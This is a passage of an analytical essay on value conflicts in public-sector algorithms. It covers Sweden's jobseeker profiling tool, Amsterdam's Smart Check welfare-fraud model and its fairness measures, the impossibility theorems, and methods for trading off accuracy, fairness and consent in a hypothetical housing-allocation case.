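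Swedish law requires a clear statement of reasons for decisions that significantly affect someone. Suppose the agency interprets this as a duty to list the main factors. A jobseeker it turns away would then know four factors but not what would have changed the result, so the new interpretation fails the test for respecification. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency gives its caseworkers a better example, in which it reduces a sickness benefit because the recipient worked 24 hours a week, more than half time. The recipient can work out that working 20 hours would not have led to a reduction.

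### Options the agency had not tried

The agency could have made several improvements without affecting accuracy. Berman and colleagues distinguish between whether people can in principle understand a model and whether the agency gives them the relevant information. The agency could have disclosed the thresholds and the estimated chances whatever model it used. If it also moved the length of unemployment into the model, it could tell someone by letter, for example, that their chance of finding work is 60% and that the programme is open to people with chances between 15% and 80%.

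Jobseekers could also use the existing network to explore "what if" questions, such as how a university degree would change their result. This needs only a new interface, but the answers could mislead them, because the network learned which people found work, and graduates may differ from other jobseekers in ways that getting a degree would not change.

Another option is to ask jobseekers about their own prospects. When the Danish employment service trained a model on both official records and jobseekers' answers, the best predictor was how long people expected to be unemployed. *Predicting re-employment* (2023) compared forecasts by jobseekers, caseworkers and a machine learning model, and found that jobseekers sometimes knew things the model did not account for. The Danish tool is a decision tree with only five variables, so a caseworker can show a jobseeker the whole tree. Asking jobseekers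 could therefore make a tool more accurate and easier to explain. A Swedish manager objected that assessments should use recorded facts. Jobseekers might misstate their prospects to get support, but the agency could test how often that happens before rejecting the idea.

The tool's accuracy matters only if it helps the agency support the right people. Fredriksson and Rambjer point out in *Prediction versus discretion* that the tool targets the jobseekers at highest risk of long-term unemployment, while others might gain more from the programme. Someone at high risk may get nothing from a course. To measure the programme's effect, the agency randomly reverses some decisions near the thresholds, but Berman and colleagues found no published results. Even if the tool predicted unemployment perfectly, the agency would still have to choose between the people most at risk and those it can help most.

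### Do values themselves conflict?

Some designers believe that values never conflict and that only the practices around them do. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *Values Never Conflict, Only Practices Do* uses this idea to argue for redesign. Its example is the work of Jeroen van den Hoven, who wants engineers to look for systems that protect both privacy and security before they sacrifice either.

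The idea is a useful guide for designers. Accuracy and explanation don't conflict in principle, and the Swedish agency had several ways to explain its decisions better without losing accuracy. But as a general claim, the idea doesn't help officials much, because they always work within some practice, with a limited budget and the technology they have. Extra places on Prepare and Match would let the agency help both the people most at risk and those who would gain most, but the money would have to come from another service. Some measures of fairness are mathematically incompatible whenever groups have different base rates, whatever model an agency builds.

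Redesign also takes time, and jobseekers need decisions in the meantime, so an agency should set a deadline for finding a better option. If it hasn't found one by then, it should treat the conflict as real and choose among the options it has.

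## Choosing between incompatible measures of fairness

Amsterdam had to choose between conflicting measures of fairness when it built Smart Check, its model for selecting welfare applications to investigate. The case is unusually well documented, since there are comparatively few independent evaluations of systems that public bodies actually use, as *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes. Amsterdam gave journalists its code and several versions of the model. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that data protection law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, and city officials ran them on the real data and returned totals for each group.

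### What the city built

Until 2007, Amsterdam sent officials to the home of every welfare applicant. By 2019, when the city began work on Smart Check, a caseworker read each application and passed suspicious ones to investigators. More than half of those investigations found no wrongdoing, according to figures a city adviser gave the Pulitzer Center. The city wanted the model to take over the first screening, so that investigators would examine fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and hoped to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

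Amsterdam had earlier used the Fraud Scorecard, which treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. Smart Check's designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They used 15 characteristics, including income and earlier benefits, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the public Algorithm Register of government algorithms. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model whose predictions are easier to trace than a neural network's. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations, and applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators.

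Deleting nationality from the data does not stop a model from treating nationalities differently. *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), the City of Amsterdam's guide for its own developers, gives the example of a school admissions model that keeps rejecting foreign applicants after its designers remove nationality, because postcodes reveal much the same information. A model that flags cases for investigation could also learn to suspect an ethnic group if caseworkers had made more mistakes about that group in the training cases. The city also admitted that "investigation-worthy", its label for a true case, was open to interpretation.

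### The Participation Council's objections

In the autumn of 2021 city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, the 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates. "We distrusted it from the start," said Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member who had helped found a group for women on welfare in the late 1970s. In response to the members' comments, the city cut the number of variables in the model and dropped age. But the members remained unconvinced after two more meetings, and after six months they stopped taking part and called for the experiment to end.

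De Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted the council would ever have agreed, because its members were too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal. The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte also reviewed the project, and all three approved it. Amsterdam's elected city council heard about it only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt the city was informing councillors rather than asking them.

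Open Research Amsterdam, the city's research platform, lists Smart Check as an example of citizen participation and credits the Participation Council with "valuable input". The council did give valuable input on the variables, but the platform leaves out the council's conclusion. The council no longer exists, because the City of Amsterdam's *Besluit van de raad van de gemeente Amsterdam tot intrekking* (2024) withdrew the ordinance that established it. An ordinance from the City of Amsterdam (2025) set up another advisory council of benefit clients and their organisations. Neither Lighthouse nor the Pulitzer Center connects these changes with Smart Check.

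The Participation Council objected to screening applicants this way at all, so a better measure of fairness would not have satisfied it. Officials went ahead, and the measure they chose determined whether they could deploy the model.

### Four measures of one model

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the model on the previous year's applications. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four measures of how the original model treated applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

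| Measure | Question it answers | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | How much of the group does the model flag? | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | When the model flags someone, how often is it mistaken? | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| Wrongly flagged share of the whole group | How much of the group does the model flag by mistake? | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | Of the people who did not need investigating, how many does the model flag? | 43.88% | 25.86% |

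The last two measures count the same people but divide by different totals. The model wrongly flagged about 177 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants. Those 177 are 17.7% of the 1,000, but 43.9% of the roughly 403 who did not need investigating.

The model put non-Dutch applicants at a disadvantage on three of the measures, but Dutch applicants were worse off on the share of flags that were wrong, meaning the flagged person had done nothing that merited an investigation. An official could therefore have used a correct figure to report bias against either group.

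The city decided to equalise the third measure, the share of each group that was wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the harm of needless investigations evenly. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

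### Why the measures disagree

The measures disagree partly because the two groups had different base rates. A group's base rate, p, is the share of its members who merit investigation. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of those members whom the model flags, and the false discovery rate (FDR) is the share of flags that are wrong.

In a group of N applicants, pN are true cases, and the model catches TPR × pN of them. Each correct flag comes with FDR/(1−FDR) wrong ones. If a third of flags are wrong, for example, there is one wrong flag for every two correct ones. The number of wrong flags is therefore pN × TPR × FDR/(1−FDR). Dividing this by the (1−p)N people who did not need investigating gives the false positive rate:

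FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [FDR/(1−FDR)] × TPR

Lighthouse's figures can be used to calculate the base rates. Dividing the wrongly flagged share of a group by its false positive rate gives the share that did not need investigating. That share is 40.3% (17.68/43.88) for non-Dutch applicants and 53.0% (13.70/25.86) for Dutch ones, so the base rates were about 59.7% and 47.0%. The model flagged about 59% of the non-Dutch applicants who needed investigating and 44% of the Dutch ones. These numbers and the hypothetical ones below are calculated from the published rates, and neither the city nor Lighthouse reported them.

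Now suppose the model had worked equally well for both groups, with a third of its flags wrong and 55% of the true cases caught in each. The false positive rates would still have been about 41% for non-Dutch applicants and 24% for Dutch ones. A group with a higher share of true cases gets more correct flags and, because a third of all flags are wrong, more wrong ones too. Those wrong flags also fall on a smaller number of people who should not have been flagged, which raises the false positive rate further.

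These implied base rates measure how often city staff labelled cases "investigation-worthy" in the data Lighthouse analysed, not how often applicants committed fraud. More than half of the training cases carried that label, whereas the Participation Council put fraud at about 3% of applications and caseworkers flagged only around 7% of the people in the system. If staff applied the label more readily to non-Dutch applicants, some of the difference between 59.7% and 47.0% comes from the staff. The equation holds either way, but an official who defends a gap by pointing to base rates has to show that the labels can be trusted.

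### What the impossibility results prove

The theory of incompatible fairness measures grew out of an American dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied, also correctly, that a high-risk label was right about equally often for both groups.

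In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) derived an equation equivalent to the one above. She showed that if base rates differ and flags are equally reliable in both groups, the false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly. She applied the equation to 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, where 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. With these base rates and equally reliable flags, the false positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants even if the tool caught the same share of reoffenders in each group. Some critics had blamed the gaps in error rates on ProPublica's choice of a low cut-off, but Chouldechova found large gaps at the higher one they preferred.

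In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. The first of their three conditions is calibration within groups, which means, for example, that 30% of the people in each group who get a score of 0.3 are true cases. The second requires the average score of true cases to be the same in both groups, and the third requires the same for people who are not true cases.

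The proof starts from calibration, which makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, p. If true cases average y and the others average x, then (1−p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = [p/(1−p)] × (1−y). Suppose true cases average 0.7 in both of Amsterdam's groups. People who did not need investigating would then average 0.44 if they were non-Dutch and 0.27 if they were Dutch. When base rates differ, both groups can have the same x and the same y only if y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction. When base rates are equal, an agency can meet all three conditions by giving everyone the same score, p, but such scores are useless for choosing whom to investigate.

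Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a system can come very close to meeting all three conditions only if it predicts almost perfectly or the groups' base rates are almost equal. Both theorems hold for any method of producing scores, so they apply to caseworkers as well as to models.

The theorems rule out equality on every measure at once, but a system far from equality can often improve on several. The hypothetical model that worked equally well for both groups is an example. Some accounts of Smart Check overstate the result. Lighthouse compares the situation to whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another, and calls this mathematically guaranteed when base rates differ.

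| Gap between the groups, in percentage points | Original model | A third of flags wrong and 55% of true cases caught in both groups |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 | 10.5 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 6.3 | 0 |
| Wrongly flagged share of the whole group | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 16.3 |

Every gap is smaller. To achieve this, the city would have needed a model that predicted better for Dutch applicants, perhaps by using more informative data about them. A cruder option was to keep the same model and cancel one in ten of the non-Dutch flags at random. The false positive rate for that group would have dropped from 43.9% to 39.5%, and the other gaps in the table would have narrowed or stayed the same. But investigators would have missed more true cases, and the city would have been treating people differently by nationality, which may be unlawful.

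An agency that assumes every gain must make something else worse may stop looking for improvements like these. It can test this assumption by calculating all four measures before and after each change to the model.

### Reasons for each measure

The measures can't all be equal, so somebody has to decide which matters most. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. The city's handbook borrows a decision tree from a University of Chicago toolkit. Developers using the tree say whether they care about who gets selected or about errors, whether they trust the labels, and whether the intervention hurts or helps people. If it helps people, as a subsidy does, the worst error is to leave out someone who needs it, so the tree leads to measures of false negatives. If it hurts people, the tree leads to measures of false positives, and developers also say which people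 the agency is most concerned about.

Equalising the share of each group that is flagged doesn't rely on labels, so biased investigators can't distort it. It is also easy to explain to the public. It suits an agency that believes the measured differences between groups are false, or that wants to counteract them. But if the differences are real, the agency must ignore strong cases in one group or investigate weak ones in the other.

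When the same share of each group's flags is wrong, an investigator has no reason to take one group's flags less seriously than another's. This measure needs data only on flagged people, and an agency can also calculate it for flags made by caseworkers. Amsterdam rejected it because it reflects the model's efficiency rather than the burden on vulnerable groups. That criticism is fair, because a model could flag half of one group and a twentieth of another and still pass if a third of the flags in each group were wrong.

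The measure Amsterdam chose takes account of that burden and needs little data. A city only has to know how many people it flagged by mistake in each group and how many people each group contains. To calculate the false positive rate, it must also know how many of the people it didn't flag were true cases, and it rarely investigates those people.

However, the false positive rate arguably fits the city's reason for its choice better. The city wanted to protect people who did not need investigating from being investigated without due cause. Even if it had fully succeeded and wrongly flagged 15% of each group, with the base rates above, a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would still have had a 37% chance of being flagged, compared with 28% for a Dutch applicant. The chosen measure does not show this difference because it divides by everyone in the group, including the people the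 city was right to flag.

When a system can lead to home visits and delayed payments, the agency has the strongest reason to prioritize the false positive rate, if it can estimate it. An applicant who has done nothing wrong can reasonably ask why their nationality should change their chance of a visit, and citing the average burden on their group would not answer that. The city could estimate the rate by investigating a small random sample of unflagged applications, although this would subject some more people to needless investigation.

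Two parts of the handbook show how easily the choice can go wrong. Equalised odds requires equal true and false positive rates, but the handbook gives the formula for the share of flags that are right. A developer who used it would check the measure that conflicts with equal error rates. The decision tree also directs developers who distrust their labels away from error-based measures and towards asking whether a decision would change if, for example, only the person's age were different. Amsterdam had admitted that its labels were subjective and still chose a measure that depends on them.

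Choosing a measure also does not settle how large a gap between groups is acceptable. The handbook mentions an American rule of thumb that treats a group's selection rate as discriminatory if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate, but advises developers to agree on their own limit with the people affected. It adds that there is no widely accepted way to set this limit.

### Reweighting the training data

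Smart Check's developers knew that the project would end if they could not correct the bias, so they changed how much each training case counted. Among the cases labelled as worth investigating, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western nationalities. They did the reverse among the other cases.

In an invented example, the training data contain 100 Western applicants, of whom 40 are true cases, and 100 non-Western applicants, of whom 60 are. Each Western true case is weighted as 1.25 cases and each non-Western one as 0.83, so each group has the equivalent of 50 true cases. The remaining applicants get the opposite weights, 0.83 if Western and 1.25 if non-Western. The model then learns from data in which nationality and the label are unrelated, so it is less likely to rely on characteristics that mainly indicate where someone comes from.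 Reweighting does not change the applicants or the base rates among the people the model will be used on.

The reweighting worked in the city's tests. Western and non-Western applicants were now almost equally likely to be wrongly flagged, and the model appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers. De Koning, who joined after the reweighting, took the result as permission to continue. The city wrote in its register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, now lists the system as out of use but still includes that claim.

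Lighthouse found that reweighting substantially widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of wrong flags, so one measure of fairness got worse as another improved. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting widened that difference too. The city had not noticed this disparity because its bias analysis did not cover whether applicants had children.

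De Zwart, the digital rights advocate, had rightly warned city officials in a letter that equal treatment of migrants overall doesn't guarantee equal treatment of migrant women. If the model wrongly flags 25% of migrant women and 5% of migrant men, and there are as many women as men, the figure for all migrants is 15%, which could match everyone else's. Officials can test for migrant women separately, but the same problem can then arise for migrant women in particular neighbourhoods. Each division makes the groups smaller and the figures less reliable, which limits what any measure of group fairness can guarantee.

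### The live pilot

The mid-2023 pilot covered nearly 1,600 real applications and failed on both of the city's main criteria. The model was supposed to flag fewer people than caseworkers, but it flagged more, and it was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. Bias also returned in the opposite direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

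Lighthouse convincingly explains the excess flags. The model was trained on data in which more than half of the cases were worth investigating, and was then used on a population in which few were, so a threshold of 0.56 was too low. The city could have raised it. The reversed bias is harder to explain, but the applicants in the pilot may have differed from those in the training data in ways that the reweighting did not account for.

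Chance is another possible explanation for the difference. Suppose the pilot included 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 88 of the women and 72 of the men. That is a 22% difference, but an unbiased model would produce one at least as large, in either direction, almost one time in five. The real numbers may have been more conclusive than these invented ones. A city that wants to detect a difference of this size should work out how many applications it needs before the pilot begins.

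Accounts of the pilot also differ. The Pulitzer Center reports that a caseworker reviewed the same applications as the model, while Lighthouse writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. Lighthouse also discloses weaknesses in its own analysis. The city could not reproduce the original split between training and test data, and its figures for the reweighted model differ somewhat from those in its earlier bias report.

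De Koning and his colleagues wanted about 12 more months to refine the model, though he conceded the city could not "definitely" say that it was not discriminating. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with enormous bias. The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. IJmker recalled a colleague suggesting that the money could have paid for staff to contact people in person.

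### Comparing the model with caseworkers

The pilot's failure fitted de Zwart's view of the project. He doubts that it is legitimate to use data about past behaviour to judge what citizens will do, which nobody can really predict. Amnesty International (2023) argues from experience that it is practically impossible to develop algorithmic systems free of bias or discrimination, and has concluded that governments should not use AI for decisions of this kind.

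The argument against stopping Smart Check is that Amsterdam went back to a process that was also biased. During the first tests, the city had measured its caseworkers in the same way as the model, which agencies rarely do, and found that the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, says stopping felt "a bit like no decision", although it was a decision in favour of the old process. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human officials, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. Van der Vliet accepts that the existing process discriminates and says the Participation Council had always said so.

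Berkers and Chen are right that cancelling a model doesn't make a process fair. But their argument would justify using Smart Check only if the model had done better than the caseworkers, and in the pilot it flagged more people without finding true cases more reliably. The city had good reason to stop even if the bias figures were inconclusive. The caseworkers' bias is a reason to improve how they make decisions. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

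The size of the gaps is not the only difference that matters in the comparison. A model applies the same pattern to every applicant in the city, whereas caseworkers' prejudices vary and may partly cancel out. But analysts can rerun a model with different data or a different threshold to see what changes, which they can't do with a caseworker, though this helps only if the city acts on the results.

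Hilde Weerts, who studied fairness methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, takes a position between the two camps. In *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, published by Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology, she says that such methods can measure a difference between groups but can't establish whether the difference is justified. She also warns against optimising a model to meet a fairness target, because there are countless ways to meet it and many have nothing to do with the reason for setting it. She partly agrees with Amnesty but thinks a careful agency could succeed in some cases. Even then, the result might not be worth the expense, and she suggests that it might be better to prevent fraud in the first place.

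A city that still wants to check some applications could select them by lottery. If it investigated a random 10% of applicants, the share flagged and the false positive rate would both be 10% in every group, apart from chance variation. With the base rates above, the share of flags that were wrong would still be about 40% for non-Dutch applicants and 53% for Dutch ones, a difference the theorems require. A lottery would waste more investigations than a good model, but the city would learn how common errors are, including among people whom neither caseworkers nor the model would have flagged.

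De Zwart would prefer the city to build an algorithm that looks for people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Its designers would also have to choose a measure of fairness, and they would probably compare how many eligible people the system misses in each group. A false positive would usually lead to an unnecessary letter instead of a home visit.

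## Ruling out options and weighing the rest

If an agency can't find a redesign that removes the value conflict, it has to choose among the options it has. These should include its current process and having no system at all, which aren't always the same. In Amsterdam, caseworkers already screened welfare applicants, whereas having no system would have meant paying applicants without screening them. If officials compare only two models from the same supplier, one will rank higher even if both are worse than the current process.

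Officials also need to compare an AI system's harms with those of the current process. *AI in Public Decision-Making* (De Fine Licht and Folland, 2025) argues that a harm counts for less against a system if it would have happened anyway. For example, surveillance by a predictive policing system counts for less if the police would have watched the same people without it. This is reasonable when choosing between the system and the current process, but a harm that both cause is still a reason to look for a third option.

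### Four ways to allocate homes

De Fine Licht and Folland imagine a city choosing how to allocate scarce public housing. It could use a deep model (a large neural network) that draws on official records and social media, or an interpretable model that uses only official records, with applicants' consent. It could also use a points system with published rules, or keep its current first-come, first-served queue. The figures below are invented. Accuracy is the share of decisions that match a full assessment of need, and the error gap is the difference between two groups' error rates.

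| Option | Accuracy | Error gap | Uses data without consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep model | 84% | 9 points | Yes |
| Interpretable model | 80% | 4 points | No |
| Points system | 72% | 0 points | No |
| Queue | 60% | 6 points | No |

The interpretable model is more accurate than the queue and has a smaller gap, so it dominates the queue. The city can therefore drop the queue without deciding how much either value matters. The points system also dominates the queue. To eliminate an option this way, officials must find a single rival that is at least as good on every value. The deep model is more accurate than the interpretable model, and the points system has a smaller gap, but neither dominates the interpretable model because neither is at least as good on both values.

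As in Amsterdam's pilot, some of the differences could be due to chance. With 200 past applications from each group, chance alone could easily shift a measured gap by four or five points. The city would need roughly a thousand from each group to tell clearly whether the six-point difference between the queue and the points system was real.

Dominance also depends on which values the city lists. Suppose it adds simplicity and grades the queue 5 out of 5, the points system 4, the interpretable model 2 and the deep model 1. Nothing dominates the queue any longer, because no other option is as simple. Longer lists generally make dominance rarer. If two options were equally likely to score higher on each value, independently of the other values, the chance that the first would beat the second on all of them would be 1 in 4 with two values and 1 in 32 with five.

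An official can therefore save a favourite option or rule out an unwelcome one by choosing which values to list. The city should ask why simplicity matters and whether it has already counted that reason. If simplicity matters only because applicants spot mistakes that staff then correct, the accuracy figure should already include that benefit. If it matters because people can understand how the city treats them, it belongs on the list. Even then, anyone who prefers the queue to the points system must think that one grade of simplicity outweighs 12 points of accuracy and six points of error gap.

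### Vague values and side constraints

Officials may agree that a system should be fair but disagree about what "fair" means. Supervaluation, a method philosophers developed for vague words, lets them rule out an option without settling on one meaning. They list every reasonable reading of the value and drop an option if the same alternative does better on all of them. For example, another supplier might offer a model that matches the interpretable model's 80% accuracy but has larger gaps between groups in overall errors, wrongful refusals and offers of a home, so the city could reject it. If the new model had a smaller gap in wrongful refusals, the city would have to decide which reading mattered most.

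The same test works for weights. Let *r* be the number of accuracy points the city would give up to narrow the error gap by one point. Each option then scores its accuracy minus *r* times its gap:

Deep model: 84 − 9*r*

Interpretable model: 80 − 4*r*

Points system: 72

The deep model beats the interpretable one only if the rate *r* is below 0.8. If officials agree that any reasonable rate lies between 1 and 3, supervaluation eliminates the deep model because it loses at every rate in that range. If 0.5 is also reasonable, supervaluation does not eliminate it.

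The city's side constraint against using data without consent rules out the deep model by itself, although De Fine Licht and Folland say that supervaluation rules it out once the city applies the constraint. The constraint would exclude the deep model even if the model were 99% accurate and had no error gap, and nobody would need to compare readings of fairness. Anyone who wants to challenge the result would therefore have to argue that the city doesn't need consent, whereas they could challenge a result that depended on supervaluation by offering one reasonable reading of fairness on which the deep model wins.

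A side constraint needs its own justification, because it can override any amount of benefit. This one protects people from having officials read posts they wrote for friends, but it protects them less well when they agree to share records only because they need a home. It may also be too broad. If a post showed that a child was in immediate danger, most people would want officials to act on it, so the city might limit the constraint to data used for ranking applicants.

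### Options that nothing beats

The economist Amartya Sen distinguished an optimal option, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal one, which is no worse than any other. An option can be maximal without being optimal when some options can't be ranked. If the city can't say that the interpretable model or the points system is better, or that they are equally good, it has no optimal option. Both are still maximal, and Sen considered it rational to choose a maximal option.

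An agency can exclude a system in favor of a rival only if the system is worse overall. De Fine Licht and Folland give the example of a system that is consistently harder to explain than a rival, and say the agency can exclude it even if it can't rank all the others. But the system that is harder to explain might be more accurate.

Maximality can also keep options that nobody should choose. Suppose the city considers a mixed system with 73% accuracy and a three-point gap. It beats the interpretable model only if *r* is above 7, and it beats the points system only if *r* is below one third, so it is not the best option at any value of *r*. But if every rate were reasonable, it would still count as maximal, because no single rival would beat it at all of them. The city should therefore also check whether each remaining option is best at some reasonable rate. At rates between 1 and 3, the mixed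 system loses to both rivals.

### Trading accuracy against equality

That leaves the interpretable model and the points system. The interpretable model scores higher if 80 − 4*r* is more than 72, or when *r* is below 2. The city should therefore choose it only if reducing the error gap by one point is worth less than two points of accuracy.

The raw error rates help officials judge this. If the two groups are the same size, the interpretable model is wrong in 18% of cases in one group and 22% in the other, while the points system is wrong in 28% of cases in both. Both groups therefore get fewer wrong decisions under the interpretable model, and anyone who sets *r* above 2 must value equality enough to accept more errors for everyone. They might do so because homes are scarce, so a mistake against one applicant can give a home to another, and because a group that repeatedly loses out may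 stop trusting the city. But the case for the points system is weaker than the zero in the table suggests.

In the Delft Design for Values Institute's *Handbook of Ethics, Values and Technological Design*, Van de Poel compares six ways to handle such conflicts. The city has tried one of them, innovation, by this stage. The other five require the city to make different judgements.

| Method | What the city must supply | Result for the two remaining options |
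|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis | A price for every value | Interpretable model if a point of gap costs less than €40,000 a year |
| Direct trade-offs | An exchange rate between values | Interpretable model if the rate is below 2 |
| Maximin | Grades that are comparable across values | Interpretable model if a four-point gap is less bad than 72% accuracy |
| Satisficing | A minimum standard for each value | Interpretable model if the minimums are 75% accuracy and a five-point gap |
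| Judgement | An argument about what each value requires | Depends on why the gap is objectionable |

If the city makes 1,000 decisions a year and each wrong one costs €2,000, the interpretable model would make 80 fewer errors and save €160,000 a year, or €40,000 for each point of its error gap. Cost-benefit analysis has converted the exchange rate of 2 into euros, but the city still has to decide whether reducing inequality by one point is worth €40,000.

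Economists sometimes find such prices by asking people what they would pay. But people usually say they would pay less to keep something than they would want as compensation for losing it. A hundred euros also means more to a poor household than to a rich one, so willingness to pay is a bad guide to how much someone needs a home. In The Hastings Center's *A Guided Tour through Inevitable Value Judgments*, Brian Mannix presents cost-benefit analysis as a largely objective way to identify the public's values, while Adam Finkel argues that it covertly depends on values. The housing example supports Finkel, at least where there is no market price.

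Officials can trade one value directly against another without pricing either in money, but the acceptable rate of exchange may depend on the starting point. For example, they might give up more accuracy to reduce a gap from nine points to eight than from one to zero. People may also refuse some trades. Van de Poel suggests that such refusals often reflect a moral obligation to reach a minimum level of a value, and that trade-offs can be acceptable above that minimum.

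Under maximin, the city compares options by how each performs on the value it serves worst, and picks the one whose worst result is least bad. This suits an agency that wants to avoid any serious failure. However, suppose the interpretable model does worst on the error gap, and engineers raise the model's accuracy to 95% while widening the gap from 4 to 4.1 points. Maximin would then require the city to prefer the old version.

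Satisficing means setting a minimum standard for each value and accepting any option that meets them all. The city doesn't need to measure the values on a common scale, but several options may pass, or none. If the city requires at least 70% accuracy and a gap of at most five points, both remaining options pass. If it requires at least 75% and at most three points, neither does. Small differences can also matter too much, since a model with 95% accuracy and a 5.1-point gap would fail the standard in the table.

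Judgement includes reinterpreting a value, as van de Poel did with biofuels. He also describes the search for new refrigerator coolants after the ban on CFCs. Engineers set limits for toxicity, flammability and environmental harm that only one of the main candidates met. Environmental groups thought the environmental limit was too lenient, and Greenpeace persuaded a former East German manufacturer to use a flammable coolant. Manufacturers had previously required a coolant that did not burn, but they then came to define safety as a low risk of explosion from the whole refrigerator. The city could similarly ask whether a four-point gap matters as much if most of the errors delay an offer by a week.

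Van de Poel recommends combining the methods. Designers first rule out options that violate clear moral obligations, then try to invent better ones, and finally make direct trade-offs among those that remain. This order makes sense because trade-offs are least objectionable once every option meets the basic obligations. But it works only if officials set the exchange rate honestly, and those who have already seen the scores can choose whichever rate makes their favourite win. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide for transport officials, advises leaders to define the top priorities with stakeholders at the start. A housing office could publish its range for *r* before it tests any models.

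### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Many agencies would rather avoid exchange rates and simply rank the options on each value, then combine the rankings. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no general method of this kind can meet a few reasonable conditions. His theorem concerned at least two voters who each rank at least three options. Van de Poel, drawing on the philosopher Maarten Franssen, replaces the voters with values. The conditions are then as follows:

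- The overall ranking covers all the options and contains no circles.
- The method works whatever order the options have on each value.
- If one option is better than another on every value, it ranks higher overall.
- The order of two options doesn't depend on whether a third is on the list.
- No single value always determines the overall order.

Suppose three systems rank, from best to worst, A, B, C on accuracy; B, C, A on privacy; and C, A, B on speed. If the city compares them two at a time and prefers the one that is better on most values, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so the ranking is circular.

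Giving points for each rank avoids the circle but breaks the fourth condition. Suppose the city gives the four housing options 3, 2, 1 and 0 points in order of accuracy, and does the same for the error gap. The interpretable model and the points system each get four points, the deep model gets three and the queue gets one. If the city removes the queue and rescores the other three with 2, 1 and 0 points, they all tie. Removing an option that nobody should have chosen moves the deep model from third place to joint first.

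The theorem rules out a method that works for every possible set of rankings and uses nothing but those rankings, so the city can still make a good decision in this case. Cost-benefit analysis, direct trade-offs and maximin avoid the theorem by assuming some comparison between values, such as the rate *r*. Satisficing and judgement avoid it by not requiring a complete ranking.

Carnegie Mellon University's *The Role of Social Choice Theory and Arrow's Theorem in Engineering Design* describes how researchers also disagree about where the theorem applies. Some think it covers every problem with several criteria or several decision-makers. Jacobs, Osseweijer and van de Poel distinguish between combining people's preferences and combining an option's performance on different criteria. A housing office may face both problems, because its officials can disagree about *r* even when they accept the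 same test results.

### Strict ranking

A city could avoid exchange rates by ranking its values in a fixed order and considering the second only when options tie on the first. The philosopher James Griffin called this relation trumping, in which any amount of one value, however small, outweighs any amount of another. Ranking the values this way gives up Arrow's condition that no single value always decides.

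As with privacy and speed, a fixed order can give absurd results. If the city ranked equal error rates above accuracy, it would prefer the points system, which is wrong in 28% of cases, to a model that is wrong in 1% of cases and whose error rates differ between groups by 0.1 percentage points. It would even prefer tossing a coin for each applicant, because the coin would be wrong equally often for both groups. A side constraint is less extreme because it only sets a limit. Once the city stops using data without consent, it can weigh further gains in privacy against other values.

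Public bodies also apply strict rankings to people, with similar results. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) uses shelter data from a large North American city to model a rule that houses every family before any single adult. With homes for only 5% of the shelter population, refugees' chance of getting one was 26% higher than other people's, although the rule didn't mention refugees. When Moon and Guha instead reserved 70% of homes for families and 30% for single adults, the difference fell to 13%. They chose those weights arbitrarily, and fewer families would get homes, so the weighted rule isn't necessarily better. But the strict rule gives single adults no chance of a home when homes are scarcest.

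### Giving harm more weight than benefit

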